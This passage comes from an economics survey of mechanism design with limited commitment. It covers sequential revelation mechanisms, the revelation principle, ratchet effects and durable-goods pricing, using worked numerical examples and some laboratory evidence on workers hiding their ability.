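In the equilibrium that Ekmekci and colleagues construct after a breach, no low-cost agent gains by breaking the silence alone. But the silent agents could just as consistently expect one another to forgive the principal and begin a new sequential revelation mechanism among themselves. The principal would prefer this to permanent silence, and with the simplified contracts the silent low-cost agents would be no worse off. A principal that expected forgiveness, however, would cheat the first cohort and start again with the rest, and the first cohort would foresee this and stay silent. The mechanism therefore depends on the remaining agents carrying out a punishment that none of them has a material reason to prefer.

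Ekmekci and colleagues attribute the silence to a loss of trust, but there is also an equilibrium in which agents distrust the principal from the start and nobody ever announces. The theory therefore shows that disclosure can happen, not that it will.

A seller of durable goods relies on a similar threat. Ronald Coase conjectured that such a seller would earn little if she could not commit to future prices, because buyers would wait for her to cut them. However, Ausubel and Deneckere (1989) proved in *Reputation in Bargaining and Durable Goods Monopoly* that as the time between offers shrinks to zero, equilibria exist for every seller payoff between zero and the static monopoly profit. In the profitable equilibria, the seller lowers her price slowly. If she cut it faster, buyers would expect a price near cost almost at once and would refuse to pay more. The low-profit equilibrium that Coase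 predicted thus serves as the punishment that sustains the profitable ones, as permanent pooling does in a sequential revelation mechanism.

To earn high profits, the seller also needs some buyers who value the good at barely more than it costs her, so that there is always somebody left to serve. If every buyer values it at clearly more than its cost, she sells to all of them within a finite time, and reasoning backwards from the last sale leads to the low price again.

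But this supply need not consist of many people. Ausubel and Deneckere point out that their result also applies to bargaining with a single buyer whose valuation is unknown. Unlike the principal, the seller owes nothing to a buyer who has already bought. *Inefficient sales delays by a durable-good monopoly facing a finite number of buyers* (2013) finds that a market with few buyers can have several equilibria, including the one Coase predicted and others in which the seller keeps her price high until some of the high-valuation buyers have bought.

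In later work on sellers, the outcome depends heavily on how buyers respond. Wolitzky (2010) considers a seller who may take payment and fail to deliver. She is no longer tempted to cut the price if buyers respond to a cut by refusing to buy. Zihao Li (2025), in *Durable Goods Monopoly with Free Disposal*, also lets quantity or quality vary. A patient seller can then sustain any payoff from the lowest buyer valuation up to roughly what she could earn with full commitment. These models have so many equilibria that they predict little unless something else determines which equilibrium people expect.

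### When agents do not know how far they can trust the principal

In the model of Ekmekci and colleagues, everybody knows that the principal can break its promises and how much it would gain by doing so. Real agents may be unsure whether a court, a regulator or a penalty clause would make the principal keep its promises. *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless* (Hongcheng Li, 2026) studies a principal who privately knows how much it would lose by breaking them. In every equilibrium that passes a standard test of beliefs, such a principal earns only what it would if everyone knew it was the least trustworthy kind.

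Li's main example is a borrower who offers an interest rate to an investor. If the borrower defaults, a court gives its endowment to the investor. A borrower known to have an endowment of at least 0.75 can credibly offer a rate of 0.5 and earns 0.25. One known to have an endowment of 0.1 can credibly offer only about 0.092 and earns 0.083. The investor would expect it to default on any higher rate.

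Suppose instead that endowments are private, and that 80 percent of borrowers are strong while the rest are weak, with an endowment of only 0.1. All borrowers might offer a rate of 0.5. The investor, fearing default, would invest 0.2. Strong borrowers would repay and earn 0.1, while weak ones would default and earn 0.3.

Now one borrower offers a rate slightly below 0.2 instead. If the investor trusts the borrower completely, the investment will also be slightly below 0.2. A strong borrower would earn about 0.16, more than before, because it pays much less interest. A weak borrower would default again and earn slightly less than 0.3, because it receives a smaller investment and never pays the interest. The investor should therefore conclude that the offer comes from a strong borrower. This inference follows the Intuitive Criterion, which says that people should not attribute an unexpected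 offer to someone who would lose by making it no matter what others believed.

Strong borrowers would all want to make the new offer, so the original arrangement breaks down. But the new offer cannot replace it, because weak borrowers would then make it too. In the only arrangement that lasts, every borrower offers 0.092 and earns 0.083, which leaves strong borrowers worse off than when they shared a contract with weak ones.

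If the same logic carried over to a sequential revelation mechanism, a principal would gain nothing from a secret ability to bind itself. Agents would assume it could break any promise about later periods, so it would have to rely on the threat of silence like any other principal. But Li's model has only one round of contracting, so a principal cannot build credibility over repeated dealings. Li notes that in earlier models of repeated relationships, private information about commitment does affect the contract. In the one-round model, a public rating or legal safeguard helps only if it improves the worst case agents must consider. A rule that makes the most trustworthy principals even more trustworthy has no effect if agents cannot tell which ones they are.

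## Could a different mechanism do better?

Ekmekci and colleagues compare only mechanisms in which all silent agents take the same contract and every announcement reveals a low cost for certain. They leave open whether the principal loses anything from this restriction. In the running example with δ = 0.95, the loss is at most about 0.027 per agent, because the simplified contracts earn 0.348 and no scheme can earn more than the 0.375 available with full commitment.

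With full commitment, the principal could use the revelation principle to limit the search to mechanisms that ask agents for their types directly. But this works only if the principal can keep the same outcomes after switching to direct questions, which it cannot do with limited commitment. Suppose there are two types of agent and both sometimes send the same vague message, so the principal stays unsure and offers moderate terms in the next period. If agents stated their types instead, the principal would know more and offer different terms, so an agent that was willing to send the vague message might prefer to lie.

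### Partial disclosure by one agent

Bester and Strausz (2001), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle*, proved that a principal who cannot fully commit can still ask a single agent only for its type. Telling the truth is always one of the agent's best replies, but the equilibrium may require the agent to lie some of the time.

They illustrate this with a principal who can commit to a wage for each report but chooses the speed of work, y, only after hearing the report. Half the agents are slow and the rest are fast. Output is worth 10y − y²/4 from a fast agent and 10y − y² from a slow one. Working at speed y costs a fast agent y²/6 and a slow agent y²/5.

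Once the wage is fixed, the principal has no reason to consider the agent's cost. If the principal knows the agent is fast, it sets a speed of 20, which costs the agent 66.7. The agent foresees this and will not admit to being fast for a wage below 67.5. The principal then earns an average of 26.25. It would earn 27.2 if it learned nothing and set a speed of 8 for everyone.

Partial disclosure is better still, earning the principal 27.5. Fast agents always report that they are fast, while slow agents tell the truth half the time and claim to be fast the other half. A third of the agents who report being fast are therefore slow, so the principal chooses a speed of 10 instead of 20 after that report. It pays 20 for a report of "fast" and 5 for a report of "slow", after which it chooses a speed of 5. Slow agents break even with either report, so they are willing to randomise.

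Two messages are enough here because there are two types. Suppose an equilibrium used three. Each type earns the same from every message it sends, so it is willing to send some more often and others less. If both types change how often they send a message by the same proportion, the principal draws the same conclusion from it and responds in the same way. With two types, these changes can always be chosen so that only two of the messages are still used. If the original equilibrium was efficient, the principal loses nothing.

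A sequential revelation mechanism discloses information in a similar way. All high-cost agents and most low-cost agents stay silent, and silence serves as the vague message. When 2 percent of the silent low-cost agents announce in a period, the principal learns as much about the pool as if every silent low-cost agent had announced with 2 percent probability.

### Hiding the report from the principal

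The principal can improve on randomised reports if it never sees the agent's original report. In *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment and Noisy Communication*, Bester and Strausz (2003) let the agent report to a device that sends the principal a garbled message. In the same example, agents report truthfully to the best device, which always passes on a report of "fast" but changes "slow" to "fast" about 20 percent of the time.

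| How the principal learns | Speeds it chooses | Profit per agent |
|---|---|---|
| It learns nothing | 8 | 27.20 |
| Agents reveal their types for certain | 5 or 20 | 26.25 |
| Slow agents randomise their reports | 5 or 10 | 27.50 |
| A device garbles truthful reports | 5 or 13.3 | 28.70 |
| Agents reveal their types and the principal can commit to speeds | 4.1 or 12 | 40.14 |

A slow agent gains 1.02 if the device passes on its report unchanged and loses 4.01 if the device alters it. The agent would never choose the loss itself, but it accepts the gamble because it breaks even on average. When agents randomise themselves instead, they must be indifferent between the outcomes, which limits what the principal can offer.

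Doval and Skreta (2020), in *Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment* (journal version 2022), extend this approach to a principal that offers one agent a new mechanism in every period. They show that the principal needs only canonical mechanisms, because these can produce every equilibrium outcome that more complicated one-period mechanisms can. In a canonical mechanism, the agent privately reports its type, and the mechanism publishes a belief, meaning a probability for each type. The report can affect the current contract only through the published belief.

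The garbling device above becomes canonical if it publishes "certainly slow" or "17 percent likely to be slow" instead of its two messages. These statements must be accurate, so the probabilities must average to the original one half. The first statement applies to 40 percent of agents and the second to 60 percent, and 0.40 × 1 + 0.60 × 0.17 is about 0.5. As usual, the agent must be willing to take part and to tell the truth. Limited commitment adds a sequential-rationality constraint, which requires the principal's later choices to be optimal given the published belief. A speed of 13.3 satisfies this constraint because it is the speed a principal would choose if it believed the agent was 17 percent likely to be slow.

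Doval and Skreta have their mechanism publish beliefs instead of recommendations about future contracts because recommendations would lead to a regress when the relationship has no end. Each future contract would itself include recommendations about later contracts.

Gerardi and Maestri show that a patient principal does no better than pooling or dismissal when the agent chooses directly from a menu. This result alone does not rule out a gain from noisy mechanisms, even with one agent.

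Han and Xiong (2026), in *Contracting with Imperfect Commitment*, object that Doval and Skreta's approach requires extra commitment, because the principal must bind itself not to look at the agent's report. The contract may lose credibility if the principal can still access the report. In Han and Xiong's alternative, the agent picks from a menu of enforceable terms and recommends what the principal should do about the rest. In the example, the agent would choose a wage of 5 and recommend a speed of 5, or choose a wage of 20 and recommend a speed of 10. The principal follows the recommendation because that speed is the most profitable, given who recommends it.

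An agent that chooses for itself will not pick an outcome that leaves it 4.01 worse off, so this method cannot reproduce the garbling device. In this example, the principal gains the difference between 27.5 and 28.7 from being able to promise not to look. Han and Xiong's result allows for infinitely many types and several principals, but only one agent.

### Several agents

The argument for using only as many messages as types fails when somebody else cares how often the agent sends each message. Bester and Strausz showed this in 2000 with a counterexample, which Evans and Reiche set out in *Imperfect Commitment and the Revelation Principle* (2007; journal version 2008).

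A principal chooses a number y after hearing from an informed agent, whose type is A or B with equal probability. The principal wants y to be 0 for type A and 2 for type B, and it loses the square of any difference. The agent's loss has the same form, but it wants y to be 0.5 for type A and 1.5 for type B. An uninformed second agent always wants y to be 1 and loses ten times the squared difference.

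With two messages, the informed agent reveals either everything or nothing. Type A, for example, would be willing to mix between a message that leads to 0 and one that leads to 1, since both are 0.5 from its ideal. But the principal chooses 1 only if the types are equally likely. Since type B always sends the second message, type A would also always have to send it, and the message would reveal nothing.

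A third message allows an intermediate outcome. Each type identifies itself half the time and says "no comment" the other half. The principal chooses 1 after "no comment", and both types are willing to randomise.

| Arrangement | Principal | Informed agent | Uninformed agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full disclosure | 0 | −0.25 | −10 |
| No disclosure | −1 | −0.25 | 0 |
| Three messages | −0.5 | −0.25 | −5 |

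Each two-message outcome leaves someone worse off than the three-message outcome does. Full disclosure is worse for the uninformed agent, and no disclosure is worse for the principal.

Evans and Reiche point out that payments between the players can solve this problem. Without disclosure, the principal and the uninformed agent together lose 1, compared with 5.5 with three messages. If the uninformed agent pays the principal 1 in advance, the principal ends up with 0 and the uninformed agent with −1, so both do better than with three messages. Evans and Reiche prove that, with such payments, Bester and Strausz's result holds again whenever only one agent has private information.

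When two agents have private information, two messages per agent can be too few even with transfers. In Evans and Reiche's example, each of two agents has two equally likely types. The second agent will reveal its type only if the principal sometimes chooses from a particular pair of actions, and the principal chooses those only when it is unsure of the first agent's type. The first agent must therefore be vague some of the time, but too much vagueness lowers the total payoff, and getting the amount right takes a third message. With three messages for the first agent, the total payoff is 1.625. With two messages each, it cannot exceed about 1.571, and transfers cannot raise it because they only redistribute the total.

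Evans and Reiche's positive result does not apply to sequential revelation mechanisms, because every agent in them has private information. Their counterexample does not settle the question either, because its agents all care about a single action by the principal. In Ekmekci and colleagues' model, each agent cares only about its own contracts, and other agents affect it only through the principal's willingness to keep its promises.

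Having several agents also complicates the ordinary revelation principle. *Principal Revelations of the Revelation Principle* (2026) shows that truthful direct mechanisms preserve the principal's optimal value in every environment only if the principal judges each mechanism by its best equilibrium. Ekmekci and colleagues judge mechanisms this way, but their mechanism also has an equilibrium in which nobody ever announces. A more cautious principal might accept a lower profit from a mechanism without that equilibrium.

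### A continuum of agents

Ekmekci and colleagues acknowledge that Doval and Skreta's result does not extend directly to a continuum of agents. The mechanism would have to keep track of the principal's beliefs about every agent, and each agent's contract could depend on all of those beliefs. Ekmekci and colleagues say it is unknown whether canonical mechanisms would still be sufficient and, if so, how to use them to find the best mechanism. *Mechanism Design and Active Systems Theory* (2026), a survey of sixty years of research, still gives Doval and Skreta's one-agent theorem as the counterpart of the revelation principle for limited commitment over time.

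The closest result comes from public finance. In *Social Insurance, Information Revelation, and Lack of Commitment*, Golosov and Iovino (2014) prove a version of the revelation principle for a government that insures its citizens against private shocks but cannot commit to future policy. Citizens randomise their reports, and the government needs only a limited number of different messages. In the 2016 version, they assume a continuum of citizens, and the government keeps its promises because citizens would reveal nothing after a breach, much as in a sequential revelation mechanism.

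However, citizens in their main model draw an independent shock each period, so a report reveals nothing about later shocks. They also cannot take a generous payment and leave. When types are permanent and agents can quit, the principal has to account for both what a report reveals about the future and the risk of agents leaving, so it cannot simply rely on Golosov and Iovino's theorem.

### What a richer mechanism could add

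A longer menu of contracts might do better. Ekmekci and colleagues note that the principal could offer silent agents any finite number of contracts, but they consider only outcomes in which agents choose at most two. A third contract might attract both types in different proportions, so the principal would learn something about the agents who took it without being certain of their types.

Doubt about agents' types could keep the principal from breaking its promises, as in the example with slow and fast agents. Suppose a tenth of the agents who receive the reward contract (1/3, 1) had high costs. They would be willing to take it, because the payment just covers their cost. If the principal then broke its promises and offered this group (1/4, 1/2), the high-cost agents would quit, and the principal would earn 0.45 per agent instead of 0.5. But each high-cost agent would produce far too much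 during the reward phase, which would waste about 0.18 of surplus per period. It is unknown whether the benefit of such a mixture can ever exceed this loss.

Assigning announcement dates at random looks more promising. In a sequential revelation mechanism, a low-cost agent can announce in any period. The optimal mechanism sets every silent agent's quantity below q*_H to make silence less attractive, which loses some surplus on each of them. The principal could instead let each agent announce only on a single assigned date. Until then, the agent would take the efficient high-cost contract, (1/9, 1/3) in the running example. On its date, it would either announce or move permanently to the lower quantities that the original mechanism sets for silent agents.

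A low-cost agent whose date has arrived would choose between announcing and staying silent forever. These options are worth the same to it in the optimal sequential revelation mechanism, so it would still announce under the original separating contracts. High-cost agents would still earn nothing, whether or not they told the truth. The principal would earn more from every agent whose date had not yet come and gain no more than before from breaking its promises, so it would still keep them, and its total profit would be higher.

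Ekmekci and colleagues do not analyse this variation, but if the reasoning is right, their restriction lowers the principal's profit. The direct gain from the variation is small. Suppose that silent agents produce 0.10 instead of 1/9, that a fifth of all agents have their date in period 0, and that half of these announce. Under the variation, only the 10 percent who decline to announce have to produce the lower quantity, instead of all 90 percent who stay silent. This raises profit in that period by about 0.0007 per agent, and the gain shrinks as more dates pass. The principal might gain more by redesigning the other contracts, since it could then cut the quantity after a refusal without affecting agents who are still waiting for their date.

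Golosov and Iovino also find a case for treating identical agents randomly. For one class of economies, they find that the government should give a random subset of citizens the insurance it would provide with full commitment, and give the rest none. Even the full-commitment insurance is incomplete, because shocks are private. In the version published in 2021, which concerns unemployment insurance, they find that the government should induce each person to reveal either everything or nothing. Ekmekci and colleagues point out that people in that model cannot falsely claim to have a job offer, whereas a high-cost agent can falsely claim to have a low cost.

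A mediator could collect agents' reports and decide when to pass them on. Lomys and Yamashita (2022), in *A Mediator Approach to Mechanism Design with Limited Commitment*, study this for a seller of a durable good who faces one buyer. In the seller's best arrangement, he first offers a discount to a high-valuation buyer, then charges the high valuation until a deadline, when the mediator reveals the buyer's valuation exactly. Because the seller expects this information, he is less willing to cut his price in the meantime. If he departs from the plan, the mediator can withhold it. Agents in a sequential revelation mechanism make the same threat by staying silent, but here it works with only one buyer.

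Lomys and Yamashita report that when a mechanism can only garble each period's report, as in Doval and Skreta's approach, a seller with an infinite horizon does best by posting prices, and Coase's prediction of low profits holds. If a mediator can store reports and release them later, the prediction fails even when the parties are very patient.

A mediator would have a harder task in the running example than in a sale, because a sale ends the seller's relationship with the buyer, while agents keep working for the principal, which sees how much each of them produces. The principal gains from low costs only when low-cost agents produce more than the others, and their higher output reveals their costs. A mediator could hide those costs only by also concealing who produced what, which Ekmekci and colleagues' model does not allow.

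Mediators can help with several participants in simpler settings. *Optimal linear-payment auction design with aftermarket collaboration* (2026) studies a seller who cannot commit to how much effort she will put in after an auction. A trusted mediator runs the auction and controls what its public signals reveal, which makes it possible to use direct reports again. But unlike the principal in a sequential revelation mechanism, this seller does not have to keep promises to earlier bidders in order to learn about later ones.

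## What else makes agents reveal their types at different times?

In a sequential revelation mechanism, the principal keeps its promises because other agents have yet to disclose their types. With only one patient agent and unchanging conditions, the principal learns nothing. When conditions change, as they often do, it can sometimes learn from a single agent without promising anything about the future.

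### Learning from one agent in bad times

Acharya and Ortner (2017), in *Progressive Learning*, study a principal and one agent whose private cost of working never changes, while the value of the work varies between periods. At the start of each period, both see the work's current value. The principal then offers a payment for a single task, and the agent either does it or stays idle. An agent that turns down an offer can still work later.

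Suppose the task costs a low-cost agent 2 and a high-cost agent 3, the same as one unit of output in the running example, and the two types are equally likely. The task is worth 4.5 in good times and 2.5 in a slump, so a low-cost agent should always work and a high-cost agent should work only in good times.

A low-cost agent that hides its cost earns a rent of 1 in every good period, because the principal pays 3. It earns nothing in a slump, because the principal won't pay 3 for work worth 2.5. Once the agent has revealed its cost, the principal pays it only 2. By revealing its cost during a slump, the agent thus gives up a rent of 1 in every good period still to come. Let N be the expected number of those periods, discounted to the present. If a slump ends with probability p each period and good times end with probability r, then

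N = δp / [(1 − δ)(1 − δ(1 − p − r))].

(The chance of good times t periods after a slump period is [p/(p + r)][1 − (1 − p − r)^t], and N adds up these chances with weights δ^t.)

To make a low-cost agent accept during a slump, the principal must pay 2 + N. If 2 + N exceeds 3, a high-cost agent would accept too, and then turn down every later offer. The principal can therefore separate the types only if N is at most 1. The same conflict ruled out separation with one-period contracts, but here the agent gives up rent only in good periods.

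| Chance that a slump ends each period | Discounted good periods ahead (N) | Pay needed to separate the types | High-cost agent's gain from taking that pay once |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 0.27 | 2.27 | −0.73 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 2.63 | −0.38 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 3.11 | 0.11 |
| 20% | 1.82 | 3.82 | 0.82 |

(The table assumes that δ = 0.8 and that good times end with a probability of 10 percent each period.)

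In the 5 percent case, if the relationship begins in good times, the principal pays 3, both types of agent work, and the principal learns nothing. Separating the types at this point would require paying 4.75, because the agent expects many more good periods. When the first slump arrives, the principal offers 2.63, and only a low-cost agent accepts. The principal loses 0.13 on that task, but afterwards it earns 0.5 from the agent in each slump period and 2.5 instead of 1.5 in each good one. If the agent refuses, the principal concludes that its cost is high and leaves it idle until good times return.

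The low-cost agent receives its whole rent in one payment, so the principal has no promise to break. The principal earns an average of 0.406 per period from the start of the slump, compared with 0.188 if it never separated the types. Full commitment would not raise this profit, because a committed principal would have the same agents work in the same periods and would owe the low-cost agent the same rent. Acharya and Ortner prove for the two-type case that the principal's profit approaches the full-commitment level as the future good times expected during a slump become rarer.

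If slumps are too short, the principal never learns the type, and neither type works in a slump. Each slump period then wastes 0.5 of surplus if the agent has a low cost. Greater patience makes this outcome more likely. At δ = 0.8, the principal can separate the types only if slumps last at least about 11 periods on average. At δ = 0.95, where the scheme with Ann and Ben works without any slump, slumps must last at least about 125 periods on average.

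With more than two cost levels, the principal may learn in steps, and the order of the shocks can have permanent effects. In one of Acharya and Ortner's examples, the agent has one of three costs. If a mild slump comes first, the two lower-cost types accept an offer that the highest-cost type refuses. The principal then employs the middle type whenever its work is worth the cost. The lowest-cost type can therefore profit so much by imitating the middle type that it never reveals itself.

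If a severe slump comes first, all three types are still possible. The middle type is still imitating the highest-cost type, so it can expect to spend more time idle, and the lowest-cost type has less reason to imitate it. The principal can now persuade the lowest-cost type to reveal itself, and does so even though the work is worth less than that agent's cost at the time. Two identical firms with identical agents can therefore end up with different profits if they face the same shocks in a different order.

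These results depend on everyone seeing the state of business. If only the principal saw it, the principal would want to make its slump offer in good times too, to learn the agent's cost cheaply. Acharya and Ortner also consider only equilibria in which the principal gets the best continuation available to it at every point, which rules out punishment by the agent. They chose this restriction to represent a lack of commitment, so in their model the slump alone produces the disclosure.

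### Sorting agents into a few groups

Punishment is central when a contract cannot specify the work. In *Grouping Agents with Persistent Types*, Malcomson (2021; journal version 2025) studies a principal and an agent whose effort no court can verify. They rely on a relational contract, an informal agreement that each side keeps because it values the future of the relationship. The agent's cost of effort e is a·c(e). Only the agent knows a, which can take any value in a range.

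Once the agent has fully revealed its type, both sides gain by moving to the highest effort they can sustain. At that level, the agent is barely willing to work rather than take its fixed pay, shirk and leave. An agent with a slightly higher cost could therefore pose as this type for one period, then take the fixed pay and shirk, and from then on do as well as the honest agent.

To keep apart two agents with costs a < a′, the contract has to prevent this imitation as well as imitation in the other direction. By posing as the higher-cost type, the lower-cost agent would gain (a′ − a) times that type's effort cost in every period. By posing as the lower-cost type, the higher-cost agent would bear an extra (a′ − a)c(e) only once. Dividing both sides by a′ − a leaves

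c(e) ≥ c(e′) + [δ/(1 − δ)] c(ê),

where e and e′ are the two agents' efforts in the period when they separate, and ê is the higher-cost agent's effort afterwards. At δ = 0.8 the fraction equals 4. Even if the higher-cost agent does nothing in the first period, the lower-cost agent's effort must then be at least four times as costly, on the scale c, as the effort its neighbour will make in each later period.

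The required jump does not shrink as the two types get closer. Effort has an upper limit, so only a finite number of jumps can fit, and agents end up in groups. Malcomson shows that when δ is above about 0.618, the finest possible sorting takes at most two periods. Agents split into groups in the first period, each group may split again in the second, and the groups then stay fixed. Everyone in a group works equally hard, so an agent whose cost is below the highest in its group keeps a rent for as long as the relationship lasts.

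The number of groups is usually small. If c(e) is proportional to e², the agents can be sorted only if δ is below 2/3, and then into at most two groups. At δ = 0.9, they can be sorted only if the cost is proportional to e raised to a power between 1.1111 and 1.1126. These limits apply to agents for whom the relationship isn't valuable enough to sustain the efficient effort. They are upper bounds, because the parties may prefer fewer groups.

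Malcomson suggests the model may explain why firms place employees in a few grades and why Toyota sorts its suppliers into a few categories. Unlike the usual ratchet models, it does not require the principal to have all the bargaining power.

### Claims that nobody can fake

In each model so far, the principal can pay only a limited amount because high-cost agents could take the money and quit. Golosov and Iovino's unemployment insurance model removes this limit because unemployed people can hide a job offer but cannot invent one. A person who falsely claimed to have an offer could not produce the output that the government would then require.

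The government is still tempted to break its promises. It cares equally about people who can work and the jobless, and once it knows who can work, it would like to make them work and leave them worse off than the jobless. The threat that people will stop revealing whether they can work restrains it, as in a sequential revelation mechanism. If offers last for one period, all production stops when people carry out that threat. If jobs last, the government still knows who is employed after it breaks a promise. Its temptation then grows with the number of people it knows can work, just as the principal's grows with R_t.

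The government can limit the temptation by learning about fewer offers. Suppose that 100 people are unemployed, half of them receive offers, and the government can keep its promises only if it learns of no more than 25. It could have everyone with an offer report it half the time, but it would then have to hold benefits down for all 100 people to make work attractive. Alternatively, it could hold benefits down for 50 people, who report every offer, and give the other 50 generous benefits and no reason to report. Both approaches reveal 25 offers, but the second distorts benefits for only 50 people instead of 100.

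Golosov and Iovino prove that this kind of rationing is best, and they compare the two groups to recipients of unemployment and disability insurance. When jobs are permanent, people in the first group report offers as they arrive, so their reports are spread over time. Their benefits may fall the longer they wait, and reporting an offer leaves them exactly as well off as keeping quiet. People in the second group receive a constant, higher benefit and never report, so some information is never revealed.

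### Rivals who would hire a revealed worker

Reporting is also safe for a worker who can leave for a good job elsewhere. *The Ratchet Effect and the Market for Secondhand Workers* (Kanemoto and Macleod, 1992) shows that competition for older workers lets firms use efficient piece rates, under which workers have no reason to hold back.

This can work even if rival firms cannot see what a worker has achieved, as Charness, Kuhn and Villeval (2010) explain in *Competition and the Ratchet Effect*. An able worker produces more at any firm, and so has a better alternative than a less able one. The paper also reports a laboratory test of the idea.

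In the running example, suppose a rival lets any worker keep the full value of its output, 2√q, in return for a fixed fee of 0.2. A low-cost worker would produce 1/4 there and earn 0.3, and a high-cost worker would produce 1/9 and earn 0.133. The rival does not need to know a worker's cost to make this offer. To keep a worker it knows has a low cost, the current employer must now let the worker earn at least 0.3. If a low-cost worker passed as high-cost, the employer would offer just enough to keep a high-cost worker. The low-cost worker would earn only 0.244 from that contract, so it would gain nothing by hiding its cost.

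Under this kind of competition, workers have no reason to delay, and all can reveal their types in the first period. A principal facing such competition would not need a sequential revelation mechanism, but it would earn less from each agent because the outside offers that protect agents also force it to pay them more.

Competition protects a worker only if the hidden information is about the worker. Kanemoto and Macleod contrast their result with one by Robert Gibbons, who showed in 1987 that all piece rates are inefficient when the firm does not know how difficult the job is. A worker who reveals that the current job is easy does not become more valuable to other firms. Kanemoto and Macleod suggest that this may be why piece rates are common in agriculture and sales but less so in many manufacturing jobs.

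The result also reverses when workers know of better ways to do the job. *Worker cooperation and the ratchet effect* (Carmichael and MacLeod, 2000) shows that in a competitive environment, workers inevitably keep such ideas to themselves and restrict their output. Firms can win their cooperation in some non-competitive settings. As Acharya and Ortner summarise the argument, the threat of future punishment may deter a firm in these settings from changing the terms.

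### Leaving some buyers for later

A seller can also make high future prices credible by delaying contracts with some high-valuation buyers, so that they remain in the market. Ekmekci and colleagues point to a 2015 model of this by Rahul Deb and Maher Said, in which the seller can commit to contracts with buyers who arrive early, but not to the terms she will offer those who arrive later.

Suppose 100,000 buyers arrive early and all value a ticket at 3. Another 100,000 arrive at the last minute, of whom 60,000 value it at 3 and 40,000 at 2. If every early buyer has already bought, the seller's best last-minute price is 2, which brings in 200,000, while a price of 3 would bring in 180,000. Early buyers foresee this and refuse to pay more than 2, so the seller earns 400,000 in all.

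Suppose she sells only 70,000 tickets early. The remaining 30,000 early buyers join the last-minute market, where a price of 3 now brings in 270,000 and a price of 2 only 260,000. She will therefore charge 3 later, so early buyers are willing to pay 3 early. Her total revenue rises to 480,000, the same as if she could commit to the later price.

This is nearly the opposite of a sequential revelation mechanism, in which the principal wants information as early as its promises allow. Here the seller gains from postponing some sales, because she isn't tempted to cut the price while those buyers remain unserved.

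### Disclosure under full commitment

A principal with full commitment can learn permanent types at once, but disclosure takes time when agents are still learning their own types. Economists call designing contracts for this case sequential screening, after a 2000 article by Pascal Courty and Hao Li.

Airline tickets are the standard example. Suppose a third of travellers fly for leisure and value a flight between 1 and 2. The rest fly for business, and their valuation is equally likely to be between 0 and 1 or between 2 and 3. Within each range, all values are equally likely. Travellers know from the start which kind they are but learn their exact valuation only later, and each passenger costs the airline 1.

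If the airline waits until travellers know their valuations, its best price is 2 and it earns 1/3 per traveller. It can instead offer two tickets in advance, one for 1.5 with no refund and one for 1.75 with a refund of 1. Leisure travellers choose the first ticket. Business travellers are willing to choose the second, because they may turn out not to want the flight. This doubles the airline's earnings to 2/3 per traveller. Each traveller discloses the purpose of the trip when buying, and business travellers later disclose whether they value the flight at more than the refund.

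Neither kind of traveller earns rent in this example, because travellers do not know their exact valuations when they sign. But the airline has to honour the refund, and a principal bound only for the current period might not.

In *Contracting for Experimentation with Private Findings* (Hongcheng Li, 2026), even the date when the agent receives information is private. A firm hires a scientist for a project of unknown quality. The work may produce a success, which both sides can verify and which ends the project. It may also produce a finding, such as a promising microscope reading, that only the scientist sees and that proves the project is good. The firm can commit to a contract for the whole project, but it can never require the scientist to pay the firm.

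Suppose that a period of work costs the scientist 1, and that it succeeds with probability 0.25 if the project is good and 0.05 if it is bad. A scientist who has made a finding will work for a success bonus of 4, which just covers the cost. One who thinks the project is equally likely to be good or bad needs about 6.7, leaving aside any effect on later periods. If the firm cut the bonus to 4 whenever the scientist reported a finding, the scientist would hide the finding for much the same reason that an agent would hide a low cost. Staying silent would keep the bonus at the higher level, for an expected gain of about 0.67 per period.

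Li shows that the firm's best contract makes bonuses depend only on time, so the firm doesn't need to ask for reports. Bonuses are high during a research stage, when the scientist works whether or not she has made a finding. They then drop permanently to the lower level, and only a scientist who has made a finding continues. Findings may arrive at many different dates, but scientists all reveal whether they have one when the bonus drops, by continuing or stopping.

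The bonuses also rise during the research stage. A scientist who makes a finding early has better odds of collecting the generous bonuses for the rest of the stage, which gives them a reason to work. This prospect is worth less as the stage runs out, so the bonuses have to rise to keep the scientist working.

The same contract is still best if the scientist can hide a finding but cannot fake one. A false report would earn at most the low bonus, which is too little to make an uninformed scientist work.

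The table compares these arrangements. "Permanent" means that the agent's private information is fixed and known to the agent from the start.

| Model | What makes disclosure possible | Number of agents | Private information | Does everyone reveal in the end? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential revelation mechanism | Threat of losing future announcements | A continuum | Permanent | Every low-cost agent does, if the best mechanism includes announcements |
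| Acharya and Ortner | Slumps that make silence less valuable | One | Permanent | Only under some patterns of shocks |
| Malcomson | Value of continuing the relationship | One | Permanent | No, agents stay in groups |
| Golosov and Iovino | Threat of losing future reports, with no fake offers | A continuum | Changes as job offers arrive | No, if the government's commitment is too weak |
| Kanemoto and Macleod | Offers from other firms | One is enough | Permanent | Yes, and at once |
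| Deb and Said | Buyers left for later, who keep the price high | Many | Early buyers learn their valuations later | Not necessarily |
| Courty and Li | Full commitment | One is enough | Buyers learn their valuations later | Initial types yes, exact valuations no |
| Li | Full commitment | One | A finding may arrive during the work | The firm needs no reports |

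## What evidence is there from experiments and workplaces?

Laboratory and field studies both find that workers hold back when they expect good results to bring worse terms, and that competition for workers or jobs can stop this. There is much less evidence for the new elements of sequential revelation mechanisms. No study described here tests whether a principal keeps its promises for fear that other agents will stop disclosing, and only a few illustrations support the predicted rise and fall in pay and workload.

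### Do workers hide what they can do?

Charness and colleagues had 159 students in France play a game about food stands on a campus. Some played firms that owned the stands. Others played talented workers, who rented a stand, chose high or low output, and kept what they earned after paying the fee. A computer played the less talented workers, who made up two thirds of the workforce.

The fee for the first week was always 15. The firm then saw the worker's output, but not the worker's talent, and set a fee of either 30 or 66 for the next two weeks. Less talented workers would refuse to pay 66, so a firm gains from charging it only if it thinks the worker is talented with a probability above 5/11. A talented worker who expects firms to reason this way does better by hiding:

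| Talented worker's output in the first week | Earnings in the first week | Fee that follows | Earnings in the next two weeks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 35 | 66 | 34 | 69 |
| Low | 22.5 | 30 | 70 | 92.5 |

In practice rounds that ended after the first week, talented workers chose high output 95 percent of the time. When later weeks followed and each worker could rent from only one firm, they chose low output in 171 of 280 cases, or 61 percent. Firms charged the higher fee 92 percent of the time after high output and 12 percent of the time after low output. At those rates, a talented worker earned about 88 on average by hiding their talent and about 72 by revealing it. Even so, four of the 14 talented workers in this treatment always chose high output.

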